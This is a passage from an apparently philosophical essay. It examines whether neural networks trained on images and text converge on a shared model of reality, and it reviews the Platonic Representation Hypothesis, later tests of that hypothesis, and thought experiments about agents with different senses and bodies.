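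The reader imagined a conversation between two inhabitants. One says that the list exists and that she is 99.99 per cent sure its entries obey the rules. The other demands every entry and, when she can't supply them, dismisses the list as nonsense. The reader thought the first was right and the second unreasonable. In Worley's version, the second inhabitant replies that the first inferred the list from inside the grid. Anyone who treats such an inference as a view from outside may make serious mistakes in extreme cases. Another commenter said that the values exist but a view of all of them doesn't.

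The grid can also contain observers with different senses. Suppose three cells in a row are on and everything near them is off. At the next step, the two end cells go off and the cells above and below the middle one come on, so the row becomes a column. The pattern then alternates between row and column forever. An observer that can sense only how many cells are on always reports three, while one that can sense only how many have just changed always reports four.

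The two observers sense nothing in common, but both their reports follow from the same list. The first observer can even infer changes that she can't sense. If she knows the rules, she can work out that a pattern of exactly three cells can't stay still. Each cell would need the other two as neighbours, so the three would form an L, and the empty corner of the L would then come on.

The example can't show that our universe has a complete list, because the reader stipulated that the grid has one. Goodman could add that "on" and "off" are the designer's terms, and that one could record the same history as a starting pattern and a series of changes. But the two records convert into each other exactly. The example does refute the common inference that if nobody inside a world could have a complete view of it, there is no complete fact about it.

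### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Neural networks let researchers measure something like Davidson's translatability. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of things outside. On this hypothesis, photographs and sentences are shadows of one world, and larger networks recover more of that world from either.

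A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a measure of how similar the network takes the inputs to be. One can't compare an image network's numbers directly with a language network's, but one can compare which things each of them treats as similar. Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture *i*, they found the *k* most similar pictures according to the image network, *N*_A(*i*), and the *k* most similar captions according to the language network, *N*_B(*i*). The score is the average share that the two have in common:

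overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*

Suppose *k* is 2 and the picture shows a ferry. The image network's nearest neighbours might be a sailing boat and an iceberg, because all three are pale shapes on the sea. The language network's nearest neighbours might be the sailing boat and a bus, because all three carry passengers. The two networks share one neighbour out of two, so this picture contributes 0.5.

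Language networks that predicted text better overlapped more with image networks. Among 78 image networks, those that could do more tasks were also more alike. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, which fits the results showing that perception and world models become more accurate when they serve more varied goals. But the highest overlap between image and language networks was only 0.16, meaning that they shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

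They also proved that convergence happens in an idealised world. A certain kind of network learns to treat two observations as similar when they occur together more often than chance would predict:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

Suppose that in the robot's kitchen a kettle boils in 10 per cent of periods, someone fills a cup in 10 per cent, and both happen in 4 per cent. If the two events were independent, both would happen in 1 per cent of periods. The ratio of the actual rate to the independent rate is 0.04/0.01 = 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2. If every event has its own picture and its own sound, a network with only a camera and a network with only a microphone will both learn the value 2.

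The proof assumes that each sense distinguishes every event. But a microphone can't pick up whether a plate is clean or dirty, and Huh and colleagues say that touch would convey an object's shape but not its colour. Agents with different umwelten miss different things, so the proof doesn't cover the cases that led Uexküll to speak of separate worlds. Huh and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that two networks can agree only as far as their inputs share information. In line with this, they found that longer and more detailed captions raised the overlap.

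### Tests of convergence in 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how much similarity would appear by chance. They shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, and measured the similarity again. After many shuffles they set a threshold τ that mismatched pairs rarely exceed, and adjusted the original score *s*:

adjusted score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ

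Larger networks can score higher by chance for two reasons. They represent each input with more numbers, which raises the chance level of some measures. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Suppose a small pair of networks scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The raw score rises with size, but the adjusted score falls from 0.22 to 0.17.

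Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all the items at once. After this adjustment, its correlation with the language network's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap between nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. They named this weaker claim after Plato's student Aristotle.

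Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a collection of 1,024 pictures, two networks may choose the same neighbour because nothing more similar is available. With 15 million pictures, the overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. An image network might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language network matches its caption with one about the same model of car. The networks agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently, which Koepke and colleagues describe as overlapping umwelten.

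Part of this fall comes from the stricter test, since ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of 1,024 pictures but less than a millionth of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, agreement stayed stable. But pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data didn't lose agreement the way image and language networks did, so the difference in fine detail seems real. It is poor evidence for separate worlds, because two networks could pick up different properties of the same car, such as its pose and its model.

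*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for agreement on a larger scale. It joined all the items in each network's representation using the set of links with the shortest total length, and found that better models shared more links. It concluded that agreement about which items are related extends well beyond local neighbourhoods, although agreement about distances is much weaker.

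In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) re-examined all these tests in *From Plato to Aristotle*. About 88 per cent of the links that an image network and a language network shared ran from an item to its nearest neighbour, so You and colleagues' measure mostly repeats the local measure.

Shi and colleagues also found that the adjustment for chance can remove a trend. The threshold for the best-matching layers depends largely on the layer pair with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair that matches best. They measured each trend as a rank correlation with model size, from −1 to 1. The adjustment changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When they compared the middle or last layers instead of searching for the best match, the adjusted trend kept its direction in all four families they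 tested.

Other technical choices matter just as much. In one family of networks, scaling the numbers differently before comparing them changed the trend at the middle layers from 0.70 to −1.00. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge on the overall arrangement of things, but there is good evidence that they partly agree on broad categories.

### How networks could agree without a shared reality

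Networks can have similar internal representations without having learned anything about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The trained models' representations had an average similarity of 0.612 by centered kernel alignment (CKA), while versions of the same models with random weights scored 0.864.

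Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' shared architecture, which processes text in much the same way before any training. They didn't adjust the CKA scores for chance, so the figures may be too high. But training also made the models less alike when measured by the overlap between nearest neighbours, which is much less prone to this problem. The overlap was 0.592 for the untrained models and 0.435 for the trained ones.

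The trained models were also more alike on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception. If similarity always came from a correct grasp of reality, it would be greatest on the problems the models solve.

This is strong evidence that a high similarity score doesn't by itself show contact with reality. It is weaker evidence against Huh and colleagues' main result, because all the models in Usama and Chang's experiment read the same problems. An image network and a language network receive different inputs, and shuffling the captions removes their overlap, so something must connect each picture with its own caption.

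That connection could be people, who decide what to photograph and write captions about what they notice. Huh and colleagues found that a language network arranges colours in roughly the same way as a network trained on images, and that both arrangements resemble human perception. The language network could have picked up its arrangement from training text written by people who can see. Agreement that comes from a shared source can also include that source's errors. If two students copy from an encyclopedia in which 5 statements out of 100 are false, they will agree about all 100.

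Huh and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that researchers often try to build systems that think like humans. They also note that available hardware favours some designs over others. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a representation depends on the test data as well as the network, so the choice of test items can affect how similar two networks look.

Human descriptions do depend on the world, since people wouldn't keep writing about ferries and harbours together if ferries never used harbours. The simplest explanation of the evidence is therefore that networks partly converge on the world as humans sense, use and describe it. This fits the selective reading better than the idea that they converge on reality independent of the human perspective. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that different models have matching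 structure but considers the Platonic interpretation unmotivated.

Similarity also leaves open what a representation is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Fodor's frog problem to neural networks. If a horse in bad light activates the same pattern as a dog, the pattern might represent dogs, or anything that looks like a dog in bad light. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't settle which it represents. They recommend studying what the representation does when the network performs a task.

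### Different senses and different actions

Agents that learn from the effects of their own actions would provide better evidence than networks that learn from human records. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes a step in this direction by training networks to predict what a simulated agent would see after a given action, in tasks such as crossing a maze and pushing a block. The networks received their visual input from different image-processing systems.

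After the first round of training, the predictors were mostly less alike than the visual inputs they received. By the tenth round they had often become more alike again, which suggests that learning to predict the effects of actions produced some of the similarity. The predictor that used ResNet, an older type of image network, stayed different from the rest but still succeeded in the maze 76 per cent of the time. It succeeded at pushing the block only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the predictor that Li and colleagues used as their standard.

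All the agents could take the same actions in the same simulations, and the predictors had the same design. The experiment therefore varied how the agents processed images, but not what they could do or which senses they had.

In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by vision alone. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that such children quickly learn to match what they see with what they have touched. If sight and touch gave access to unrelated worlds, the children would have no match to learn. But each child has both senses and can practise using them together.

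A harder test would use two robots that had learned separately, without human text or pictures. One might have wheels and a camera, and the other legs and a sense of touch. We shouldn't expect their representations to be very similar even if they share a world, because different things matter to them. Dana and Sam are an example of this, and the table applies Warren's limit of 0.88 times leg length to four steps.

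| Height of step | Can Dana climb it? | Can Sam climb it? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | Yes | Yes |
| 70 cm | No | Yes |
| 80 cm | No | Yes |
| 90 cm | No | No |

Sam's and Dana's answers match for only two of the four steps, but a single rule gives all eight answers from step height and leg length. Sam can use the rule to predict that Dana will fail at the 80-centimetre step, although he climbs it himself.

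The robots should therefore try to translate as well as compare similarities. They could use some of the objects in a kitchen to learn a rule for converting one robot's descriptions into the other's, then apply it to the rest. If the wheeled robot could correctly predict which pans the legged robot could lift, without lifting them itself, neither shared training data nor a shared body could easily explain its success. The theorems linking competence to world models give some reason to expect this success where both robots' goals depend on the same facts about the pans.

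A failure to translate would be harder to interpret. The robots might need more examples, or their goals might depend on different facts, for example if one bets only on pans and the other only on cupboards. Even if no translation ever worked, we would still be describing two robots in the same kitchen, and Davidson would ask how we knew they shared it.
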